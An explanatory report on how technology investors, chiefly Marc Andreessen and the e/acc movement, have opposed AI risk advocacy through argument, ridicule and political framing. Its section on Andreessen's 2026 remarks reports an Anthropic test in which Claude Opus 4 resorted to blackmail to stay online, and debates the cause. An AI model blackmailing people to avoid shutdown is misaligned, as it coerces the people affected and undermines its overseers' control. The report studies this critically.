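# How technology investors and executives have opposed AI risk advocacy, and what ridicule and political framing have done to the debate

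## What the two sides disagree about, and the words they use

AI risk advocacy is the effort to persuade the public and governments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and needs safeguards. The advocates include scientists, non-profit groups and the heads of some AI companies. Since 2023, several of the best-known investors and executives in American technology have opposed them. These opponents have made arguments about the technology and its regulation, and have also mocked the advocates or questioned their motives.

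### What the advocates claim and want

Advocates mostly worry about loss of control and misuse. Developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and they cannot fully predict what a trained system will do. Advocates fear that companies will build systems more capable than people, with aims that nobody chose, and be unable to stop them. A person with bad intentions could misuse a capable system even if it did not surpass human abilities. In *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, Bova (2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, listed AI-made bioweapons among the dangers.

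Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Advocates usually express it as a probability, but their estimates are judgments rather than measurements, and they vary widely. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest prize) for helping invent modern AI, put the chance at 10% to 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the AI company OpenAI in 2024, puts it at about 80%, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026).

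Two documents brought the dispute to a wide public in 2023. One was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that appeared in March, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a non-profit chaired by the physicist Max Tegmark, asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization". It asked labs and outside experts to spend the pause writing shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. Its longer-term requests were new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It did not ask for a halt to all AI research. The letter has 31,810 signatures, but no major lab paused. Some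 early signatures were fake, including one for Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a much shorter statement, a single sentence that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that the statement was short because people find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The statement contained no proposal, so people who would have disagreed over any proposal could sign it. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Hinton and his fellow Turing laureate Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.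 Leaders of Meta did not sign. Critics have since questioned why three chief executives signed a warning about the kind of product they were building.

The Future of Life Institute went further in late 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing AI that far surpasses people until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety covered it in its newsletter. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, among the first signers.

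### Who objects, and to what

The critics are several groups, and some of them want opposite things.

Investors who want light regulation include Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement for developing AI as fast as possible, holds similar views. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, this side worries that governments could use AI rules as tools of control, and that large companies could use safety rules to shut out start-ups and openly published models. It also worries that delaying AI means lives not saved and discoveries not made. Someone can hold these views and still accept that AI could cause harm, as long as they think regulation would cause more.

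Other critics find the catastrophe itself implausible. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, does not share their alarm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society and still count as "normal". They argue that utopian and dystopian forecasts both mistakenly treat AI as something like a separate species.

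A third objection came from scholars on the left within days of the pause letter, whose first footnote cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) dismissed the letter as "fearmongering and AI hype" that drew attention away from harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They agreed with the letter's proposal for watermarks, and they also called for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and making them accountable for what their products generate. These critics want more regulation than the investors would accept. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, has since extended the charge of hype to the field's name, which she says has been a marketing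 term since its first use.

Some people accept the risk but reject the proposed remedy. When Tegmark promoted the superintelligence statement in an online post, a commenter who works at OpenAI agreed that AI needs thoughtful regulation but declined to sign. The commenter pointed out that "superintelligence" has no agreed definition, and thought a ban would push companies or nations to develop AI in secret, which the commenter considered terrible for safety. Another commenter had signed the 2023 sentence but objected to "public buy-in" because the public once opposed the smallpox vaccine and seatbelt laws. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now call advanced AI transformative and take its risks seriously, but they would put more effort into society's ability to withstand harm.

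People who agree that a danger exists can still disagree widely about policy. Within two weeks in July 2026, three chief executives published different remedies, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that open models give defenders better tools against cyberattacks. Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips.

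### The advocates' own quarrel

Tegmark's post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, divides the advocates into those who would race to superintelligence safely and those who would not race at all. The first camp thinks somebody will build it regardless, so a careful company or country should get there before a careless one. Tegmark belongs to the second camp. He offered the 2025 statement to the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies, and none signed. Several readers disliked his question. One complained that it left out his own position, which is to seek worldwide coordination and also prepare in case it fails.

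The quarrel gets bitter over Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, reportedly because they distrusted OpenAI's leadership on safety. Anthropic's defenders, Justen writes, argue that only a company at the frontier can do the necessary research, press its rivals into better commitments and warn others if something goes wrong. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the sternest advocates of stopping AI development, does not condemn that reasoning outright. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he concedes that he is not confident what the right course is in such circumstances. But he argues that people who take on such a dangerous task owe the world every effort to change those circumstances, and that Anthropic's leaders fall short of this.

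On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined a coalition against the company. The signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* do not fit neatly into two sides. They include Hendrycks, Tegmark and Soares, but also Guillaume Verdon, who helped start effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the ideas behind both that movement and AI safety.

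### Five terms

**Doomer** is a mostly derisive name for someone who thinks AI may well cause catastrophe. Strictly, it means someone who considers extinction nearly certain, but speakers also apply it to people who put the chance at one in ten. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sacks has blamed "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. The phrase echoes "military-industrial complex", so it both mocks these people and implies that organised money is behind them.

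**Effective altruism** (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It began among Oxford philosophers and donors concerned with extreme poverty, then turned increasingly to existential risk. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $530 million to work on AI risk since 2016, according to Justen, whose employer it funds. Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. Critics often use the movement's name as an accusation. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, counts effective altruism among the beliefs of an "AI cult".

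**Regulatory capture** means that a regulated industry, or one firm in it, shapes the rules for its own benefit. In September 2026 the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said on the PBS NewsHour that Sacks applies the term to Anthropic's warnings.

**Virtue signalling** means taking a moral position to look good, and people who use the phrase are usually calling someone insincere. The MisAnthropic Statement makes this kind of accusation without using the phrase when it says that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public".

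**Framing** means presenting an issue so that one aspect of it stands out. Justen found that "beat China," for example, is used to support contradictory policies. Some safety advocates say that regulation will beat China because it builds trust, which speeds adoption. Their opponents say that leaving companies alone will beat China. The two sides also use the phrase when they argue about chips, one to support denying them to China and the other to support selling them.

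Even neutral-sounding labels imply judgments. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, observe that calling present harms "near term" hints that the people who study them are short-sighted. Reserving the word "safety" for extinction risk implies that a biased police algorithm endangers nobody.

### Three ways to answer a warning

A critic can dispute the claim, attack the speaker's motive, or ridicule the speaker, and most real replies mix these. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", objected that nobody could tell what the letter calling for a pause meant by "more powerful than GPT4". That disputes the proposal, and it is a good objection whoever makes it. She also raised the question of motive, saying that the letter put forward a narrative that "benefits the supporters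 of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* reports that some people suspected the motive of Elon Musk, who had signed the letter and was reportedly about to open his own AI lab. They thought he wanted the pause in order to catch up.

Ridicule sometimes contains an argument. Critics who call a language model "spicy autocorrect", an expression that Bristow and colleagues record, are claiming that it merely predicts text and can do nothing much worse, and a reader can examine that claim apart from the joke. Maréchal's term for believers in superintelligence, "kooks", contains no such argument, although the rest of her essay makes a case about concentrated power.

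Motive is harder to judge because it is sometimes excellent evidence. Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that a beam in the attic has rotted and that a new roof will cost $20,000. If the homeowner has only the roofer's word, the $20,000 is a good reason for doubt. But if the homeowner can push a screwdriver into the beam, the fee is irrelevant to whether the beam is rotten, though it is still relevant to whether the house needs a whole new roof.

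Some warnings about AI rest on a company's account of what an unreleased model did in a private test. Outsiders have to take the company's word for it, so its interests matter. Other warnings argue from published experiments, and readers can check the reasoning themselves. Even when a warning is sound, the rule its author recommends may happen to benefit the author's firm, so proving that the author is sincere doesn't necessarily answer the charge of regulatory capture.

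In defending the advocates, Alexander offers strong evidence against the theory that companies invented the fear of AI to sell products. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also links to a transcript from October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, in which Amodei discusses the danger. This evidence does not show that the fear is correct, or that the rules Anthropic favours are fair to its competitors. Alexander also mentions, in a parenthesis, that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. LeCun's scientific arguments can also be checked directly, and his company's value does not refute them.

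Advocates attack motives as readily as their critics do. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups amplify the campaign against AI warnings for their own reasons, but acknowledges that the groups issuing the warnings are also well funded.

The account of each case, beginning with Andreessen's 2023 essays, therefore covers what the critics said, the argument behind it, who on either side stood to gain, how the other side replied, and what followed.

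## Marc Andreessen's case against AI risk advocates, 2023 to 2026

Before becoming an investor, Marc Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the 1993 browser that helped popularize the web. On 6 June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, his firm, a16z, posted his 7,000-word essay attacking such warnings and the people who give them. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*. Thompson generally agrees with him about AI but pressed him on the essay in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*.

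### The benefits and the five fears

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) writes that smarter people do better at almost everything social scientists measure, and that intelligence gave us medicine, law and art. AI can add to human intelligence, he argues, and so improve all of these. He foresees a tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist and head of government, faster growth, and fewer deaths in war because commanders will make fewer mistakes. He concludes that developing AI is "a moral obligation".

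Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who wrote critical notes on the essay, objected that Andreessen had counted only the successes of intelligence. Jacobs argued that intelligence has also produced weapons, and that AI would also give better advice to a ruler who wants to kill more people.

Andreessen then takes up five fears, beginning with extinction. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", meaning that it attributes to AI a property that things of its kind cannot have. He argues that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He says that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

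Most advocates would agree that AI is not alive. A chess program isn't alive either, but it will take an opponent's queen to win, whether or not it wants anything in the way a person does. The far more capable systems that advocates fear could likewise harm people who were merely in the way, without hatred or a survival instinct. Andreessen does not discuss this possibility. His statement that people control AI also assumes the point in dispute. Jacobs pointed out that chatbots had invented court decisions, though nobody designed them to.

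Andreessen has a better argument when he asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Advocates who want governments to act should answer these questions, and researchers have since built tests of how models behave under pressure. But the same questions apply to Andreessen, because "AI will never do this" is also a forecast, and he doesn't say what would change his mind.

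The second fear he addresses is that AI will damage society through hate speech and misinformation. He thinks efforts to prevent this will end in censorship. On social media, he argues, activists and officials kept extending what began as narrow bans on terrible content, and control over AI would matter far more because AI will be "the control layer for everything". The headline of Gordon (2023), *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, comes from this passage. Andreessen offers no example of an AI company suppressing too much. He also attributes the term "alignment" to people worried about social harms, but the people most afraid of extinction had used it for years to mean getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Still, he asks whose values a system should follow, and that question arises with any alignment method.

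Andreessen argues that fears of AI taking people's jobs rest on the "lump of labor fallacy", the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. When machines make production cheaper, prices fall, people spend what they save on other things, and new industries hire the workers that the old ones let go. Workers with better tools also produce more, so employers bid up their pay. This describes the last two centuries fairly well. Andreessen extends it to a world where machines do all existing work. He predicts that prices would drop to almost nothing and demand would rise enormously, creating new jobs, and that the cycle would repeat if machines took those jobs too. But cheap goods help people who have some income, and he doesn't explain where wages would come from if machines kept taking the new jobs. That October he added the principle of comparative advantage, by which even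 someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. The principle gives a reason to expect that people would still find work, but it doesn't establish how much that work would pay.

Andreessen responds to the fear that AI will increase inequality by arguing that companies make the most money by selling to everyone, so AI will reach everyone, as cars and phones did. His example is Elon Musk, who sold an expensive sports car to fund cheaper cars and became the richest man in the world. The example supports his claim that the product will spread, but it does less to address concerns about who gets the profits.

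Andreessen accepts the fifth fear, that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI to do harm. He rejects a ban because, he argues, AI is "math and code" that anyone can learn from free courses, and stopping its spread would require a world government watching every computer. He would rely on existing criminal law and on defensive uses of AI, such as cryptographic signatures that prove a video is real. Some advocates share part of this position. It works best where defenders get the tools before attackers do and where a society can survive the first attack, since prosecuting someone after a pandemic would be too late.

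Beyond these five, he thinks the greatest risk is that China will win "global AI dominance". He therefore wants large companies and start-ups to build as fast as they can, open-source AI to face "no regulatory barriers", and governments to work with companies on defence and on beating China. The China argument evidently worked on politicians. Mollman (2023) reports, in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*, that Andreessen found his conversations in Washington "go very differently" once someone mentions China.

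### Baptists and bootleggers

Before answering the five fears, Andreessen explains why people want AI regulation, using a theory that the economist Bruce Yandle published in the magazine *Regulation* in 1983. Yandle had noticed that laws against selling liquor on Sundays had two groups of supporters. Baptists campaigned for them openly on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them quietly and profited, because the laws closed their legal competitors one day a week. Yandle argued that regulations tend to pass and last when they have both kinds of support, since one group supplies a respectable reason and the other has money at stake.

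Andreessen moves the story to national Prohibition in the 1920s and applies it to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe in existential risk: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI vendors and kept out start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis. He writes that reformers wanted to end "too big to fail", and the big banks grew bigger. They did, but that alone doesn't show that they shaped the law or grew because of it.

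Andreessen had reasonable grounds to suspect self-interest behind calls for AI regulation. Three weeks before his essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most capable models. A company worth billions could easily afford a licence that cost $5 million a year in lawyers and testing, but a start-up with ten employees would go out of business. Under Yandle's theory, legislators should look for provisions like this and ask whether exempting small developers would remove the problem.

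The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory can't establish whether AI is dangerous. Alcohol causes cirrhosis of the liver whether or not bootleggers profit from a ban on it. Andreessen more or less concedes this when he writes that the bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right". He adds that impugning motives isn't enough and that he should consider the arguments on their merits. He returned to the comparison in July 2023 on a podcast that a16z sponsors. Fortune (2023) summarised his view as a claim that bad-faith actors had co-opted legitimate calls for regulation.

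Elsewhere in the essay, Andreessen uses "bootlegger" more broadly than Yandle did. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, and he includes universities, think tanks and media outlets among those who pay them. Yandle's bootlegger profits from the restriction itself, whereas a university researcher earns the same salary whether or not Congress passes a law. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI as well as some concerns. He called the accusation against them "a plain old lie".

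The same theory can apply to opponents of regulation. Programmers who believe in open software on principle would be the Baptists, and investors in start-ups that would have to comply with new rules would be the bootleggers. Andreessen ends the essay by promising that his firm will back as many AI engineers as it can. Jacobs complained that Andreessen examines everyone's motives except his own, although "the more AI succeeds the more *he* gets paid". The complaint is fair, but it doesn't refute Andreessen's argument.

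### The charge that AI risk is a cult

Andreessen says he would not normally question the motives of sincere believers, but does so here because their position is so extreme. He offers three explanations. He says scientists and executives who build AI and also warn about it are boasting, and quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". He says professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". The rest, he says, belong to a cult, one of the thousands for which California is famous, and he mentions the Manson Family and Heaven's Gate. He says the cult's wealthy donors included, "until recently", Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive whom US prosecutors had by then charged with fraud.

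To support the comparison, Andreessen copies Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a sudden transformation of the world is coming, and inserts AI terms in brackets. The arrival of AI becomes the transformation, and bans and airstrikes become the dramatic events that believers think can change its course. The comparison is partly fair. The early AI safety community was small and close-knit, had its own jargon, and expected one event to determine the course of history. A group like that can convince itself of something false. But people who correctly foresee an unprecedented event will also sound like this, so the resemblance is a reason to check the community's reasoning, not evidence that the reasoning is wrong.

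Andreessen had just faulted the advocates for holding a theory that nothing could falsify, but his own three explanations give him a reason to dismiss any advocate's warning. In his account, those who build AI are boasting, those who study its dangers for a living have a financial motive to promote them, and the rest have joined a cult.

Andreessen supports the charge of extremism by linking to an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote for *Time* in March 2023. Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large training runs and argued that governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a data centre that violated it, which is the basis for Andreessen's reference to airstrikes. Jacobs, who thinks Yudkowsky is "pretty weird", objected that Andreessen had treated one of the most extreme critics as typical. Neither the pause letter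 nor the one-sentence statement called for violence.

### The manifesto and its enemies

Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023. It is about 5,000 words long, with many short sentences that begin "We believe", and covers markets, energy and population as well as AI. Fortune (2023) described it as a defence of libertarian capitalism and "a tirade against collectivism, institutions, and risk management".

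Under the heading "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He claims that a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life has gone on for sixty years under various names. The names he lists are existential risk, sustainability, ESG (environmental, social and governance standards for companies), the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, social responsibility, stakeholder capitalism, the precautionary principle, trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management, de-growth and the limits of growth.

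The ideas on Andreessen's list have little in common. Every bank and hospital practises risk management, de-growth is a fringe position in economics, and trust and safety departments remove child abuse images from websites. The list includes existential risk without giving a separate argument against it. Readers who already dislike ESG learn to group existential risk with it, so the dispute over AI becomes part of a larger quarrel between business and its political critics. Andreessen adds that people who hold these ideas suffer from "ressentiment", a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage, which is hard to reconcile with his assurance that he is attacking only ideas.

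Andreessen argues against the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people who introduce a technology should show that it is safe before they spread it. He blames this principle for the world's failure to build more nuclear power plants, which he calls perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime. He gives no figures, but he is right that caution also has victims. They are hard to see because nobody can name the people a missing technology would have saved.

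Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

### Does delay kill?

We can test the claim with invented numbers. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent 2 million of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths through better medicine and safer cars, and that a one-year pause in AI development would delay this benefit by a year. The pause would then lead to 2 million additional deaths. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, and that a year of safety work would reduce it to 0.9%. That reduction of 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives on average (0.001 × 8 billion), which is more than the 2 million lost to the delay.

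The break-even point is 2 million divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 4,000. If the pause reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than that, it saves lives on average. The result changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Deaths AI would prevent in a year | Reduction in the chance of extinction from a one-year pause | Lives saved by the reduction, on average | Net effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
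| 2 million | 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | 6 million saved |
| 2 million | 0.01 percentage points | 0.8 million | 1.2 million lost |
| 2 million | none | none | 2 million lost |
| 30 million | 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | 22 million lost |

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends less on the size of the danger than on whether the pause would reduce it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could still oppose a pause if they thought the laboratories would learn nothing useful in a year. The pause could even raise the risk if a less careful developer used the time to catch up. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could support a pause if a year led to real progress. The calculation also leaves out future generations. Andreessen thinks the population could grow to 50 billion or more, and if it did, extinction would mean the loss of far more than 8 billion lives.

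Andreessen can skip all this because he already treats the chance of extinction as zero. If AI has no more goals than a toaster does, a pause has no benefit, and any deaths that AI could have prevented during it are needless. His accusation of murder therefore depends entirely on the argument about goals in his June essay, and adds no evidence for that argument.

Another problem with the word "murder" is that it would apply to drug regulators too. A regulator who makes a company test a heart drug for three years will, if the drug works, have let some patients die. Economists have criticised the US Food and Drug Administration for this, sometimes rightly, but hardly anyone calls the regulator a murderer, because the trials also stop drugs that kill. The harm also depends on what the rule delays. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter, for example, would have left a hospital free to use an existing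 program to read scans.

### Replies to the manifesto

Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen, who would be a star guest at Schumer's forum on AI eight days after the manifesto appeared.

Many of the replies matched Andreessen's tone. Vice compared the manifesto to the ramblings of a student who had just finished his first Ayn Rand novel, and used its headline to draw attention to his inclusion of Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, an Italian futurist and early fascist, among his "patron saints". A critic on the Genetic Literacy Project's website turned his charge of cult behaviour back on him by calling the document "more a religious catechism than a 'manifesto'", but neither this nor Vice's mockery addressed whether a pause would save lives.

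People who liked technology as much as Andreessen did raised more useful objections. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, calls himself a techno-optimist. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, he writes that optimism means working for a good future and "not just declaring that one is inevitable".

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that November. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called his feelings about techno-optimism "warm, but nuanced". He agreed that most technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it could surpass its makers, and he wanted developers to favour technologies that help people defend themselves, such as better protection against pandemics and cyberattacks. Andreessen had also proposed defensive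 uses of AI, in answer to the fifth fear on his list. Buterin extended the idea to the first fear, which Andreessen had dismissed.

### What Andreessen has argued in 2026

Andreessen has kept most of these positions. In the spring of 2026 he declared that "'AI job loss' narratives are all fake". Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site, contrasted this with layoffs at Meta, which had just cut 8,000 jobs, and at Intuit, which had cut about 17% of its staff. On *The a16z Show* of 11 May, Andreessen said that large technology companies have always employed two to four times as many people as they need, and that AI gives them an excuse to cut. He also noted that private employment had grown by more than federal employment had shrunk. Neither side's evidence settles much, because a company may well blame AI for cuts it wanted anyway, and total employment can rise while AI eliminates particular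 kinds of work.

His view of misuse has hardly changed either. On 2 May the writer Ramez Naam posted that safety has to work across the whole AI ecosystem because, however safe one company's model is, anyone can download open models and remove their safeguards. Andreessen (2026) reposted this with the comment "Co-sign."

In the May episode Andreessen also made a new argument, that AI risk advocates' own writing had led a model to behave in the way they feared. In 2025 Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to stay online in a test set at a fictional company. Andreessen said Anthropic had now traced this behaviour to doomer literature in the training data, and that the model had learned the doomers' scenarios and acted them out. According to *Marc Andreessen on Builder Culture in the Age of AI* (2026), an unofficial summary of the episode, the advice was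 to avoid building a killer AI, and then to avoid training it on data that teaches it to be one.

Anthropic's finding is real, but narrower and less certain than that. The company thinks the main cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The Next Web (2026) quoted the researchers' hedge, "We believe". Anthropic's description would cover decades of films and novels as well as essays by people who worry about AI. Andreessen himself listed *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* in 2023 as sources of the fear of AI, and both are older than the AI safety movement.

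Even if Andreessen is right about the cause, a blackmail message that a model sends by imitation does the victim the same harm. He could say that the model was only imitating a story and had no more desire to survive than an actor playing Macbeth has to be king. The Next Web offered a similar reading, in which the model matched a pattern and nothing mysterious happened. But the finding also means that a company trained a system on a vast quantity of text and got behavior it had not chosen, which is what advocates had been warning about. Andreessen's remedy, choosing training data more carefully, is a safety measure, and it would not require anyone to stop writing about the danger, because a developer can leave such writing out of the training data or add other examples.

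Andreessen has a stronger case when he accuses Anthropic of running a fear campaign about its own product. Willison (2026) quoted a member of the company's alignment team who had told a journalist that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people". This is a good reason to ask how contrived the test was and how often the behaviour appears in ordinary use, but the recorded behaviour still occurred.

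Andreessen has also used satire. Coinlive reported on a long X post in which he set two exaggerated stories about AI regulation side by side. In the first, regulators smother garage start-ups, and earlier regulators of the same kind would have banned the horse-drawn carriage. In the second, regulation brings order, safety and an enormous industry of compliance staff. He drew no explicit conclusion, though the second story praises regulation for the things he dislikes about it. Satire like this is hard to answer because the author can disown any claim a critic takes from it.

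Coinlive carried the post alongside news that the US government, under a president whom Andreessen had supported, had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on national security grounds. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, wrote that by late June the government had relaxed the order for about 100 listed US companies and agencies and had applied the same restrictions to OpenAI's newest models. He laughed at safety activists who had spent years asking for restrictions and objected when they got some. He also pointed to the technology figures who had urged people to vote for Trump. He himself complained that unqualified officials were banning and unbanning products "with no process or transparency".

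## Effective accelerationism: memes, ridicule and the charge of virtue signalling

A year before Marc Andreessen published his essays, a small group on Twitter (now X) began attacking AI risk advocates with jokes. This was the start of effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), whose members call anyone who would slow AI down a "decel", short for decelerationist.

### From a joke to a movement

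The founders of effective accelerationism got to know each other in Twitter voice chats at three or four in the morning, with perhaps 20 people listening. Two of them, known as Beff Jezos and bayeslord, told Andreessen this in early March 2023, according to diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), an informal transcript whose wording is approximate. Jezos said they bonded by "ripping on EAs and AI safety", and because effective altruism was popular they "decided to troll them a bit". The movement's name parodies effective altruism. In The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova writes that Jezos announced the movement in May 2022 and admits that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", internet slang for a deliberately silly or provocative message.

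The founders had serious reasons too. Bayeslord had read *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if some future invention let a few people destroy civilization, only extremely effective policing and global governance could stop them. Bostrom was exploring a hypothesis, but bayeslord took the paper as a recommendation for world government and total surveillance. He also saw Sam Bankman-Fried, who shared Bostrom's concerns, gaining political influence. Jezos knew talented people who had become depressed from reading about AI doom, and he wanted to offer them a more hopeful culture.

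Jezos stayed anonymous until December 2023, when Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The magazine cited a university laboratory's comparison of voice recordings, and argued that the public had an interest in knowing who he was. The Jezos account had about 67,100 followers by then, according to Studio Dirt. Verdon posted a photo of himself the day after Forbes named him. Later that month he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he was "for billionaires", and compared their power to "proof-of-stake voting", Fortune (2023) reported. Proof of stake is a cryptocurrency system in which people who hold more coins have more say.

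Verdon had also founded Extropic, a company that designs AI hardware. He therefore stood to gain from the growth he was promoting, and his readers could not take that into account while he was anonymous.

### The appeal to physics

The movement's doctrine appears in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which its founders posted on Substack in July 2022. They start from a theory by the physicist Jeremy England about how life could have arisen. England proposed that when an outside source of energy, such as sunlight, acts on matter, the matter may rearrange itself into forms that absorb more of the energy and give it off as heat. Living things do this well, and so do the copies they make of themselves. The founders extend the idea to intelligence, which helps living things find more energy, and then to capitalism, which they consider a form of intelligence because it moves resources to where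 they are useful. They conclude that the universe favours larger and smarter civilizations, and that people should follow this "will of the universe".

The physics behind this is a result called the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In simplified form, it compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

ΔS is the entropy (roughly, disorder) that the process adds to the world, and k is a constant. If ΔS is 10k, the process is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. The ratio is much larger for a dropped egg, which is why broken eggs don't reassemble. But the theorem compares a process only with its own reverse. To compare two different futures, we also have to know how easily matter can reach each of them. For example, a forest fire produces entropy much faster than a living forest does, but most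 forests are not burning. The founders skip this step when they write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy.

Even if the physics were correct, it would not establish what anyone should do. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that a description of how things are does not, by itself, show how they ought to be. A reader of the *Notes* applied this to medicine, imagining a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her death, and who explains at length how the nitrogen in her body will nourish younger organisms. The doctor is right about the nitrogen, but that is no reason to let her die. Someone who thinks that more intelligence in the universe would be good needs to argue for that separately.

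The founders also make a case against central control that doesn't depend on the will of the universe. They argue that regulators rely on simple models of a complicated society, cannot see most of what happens in it, and impose their mistakes on everyone at once. Competition, they say, does better because it tries many things. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more.

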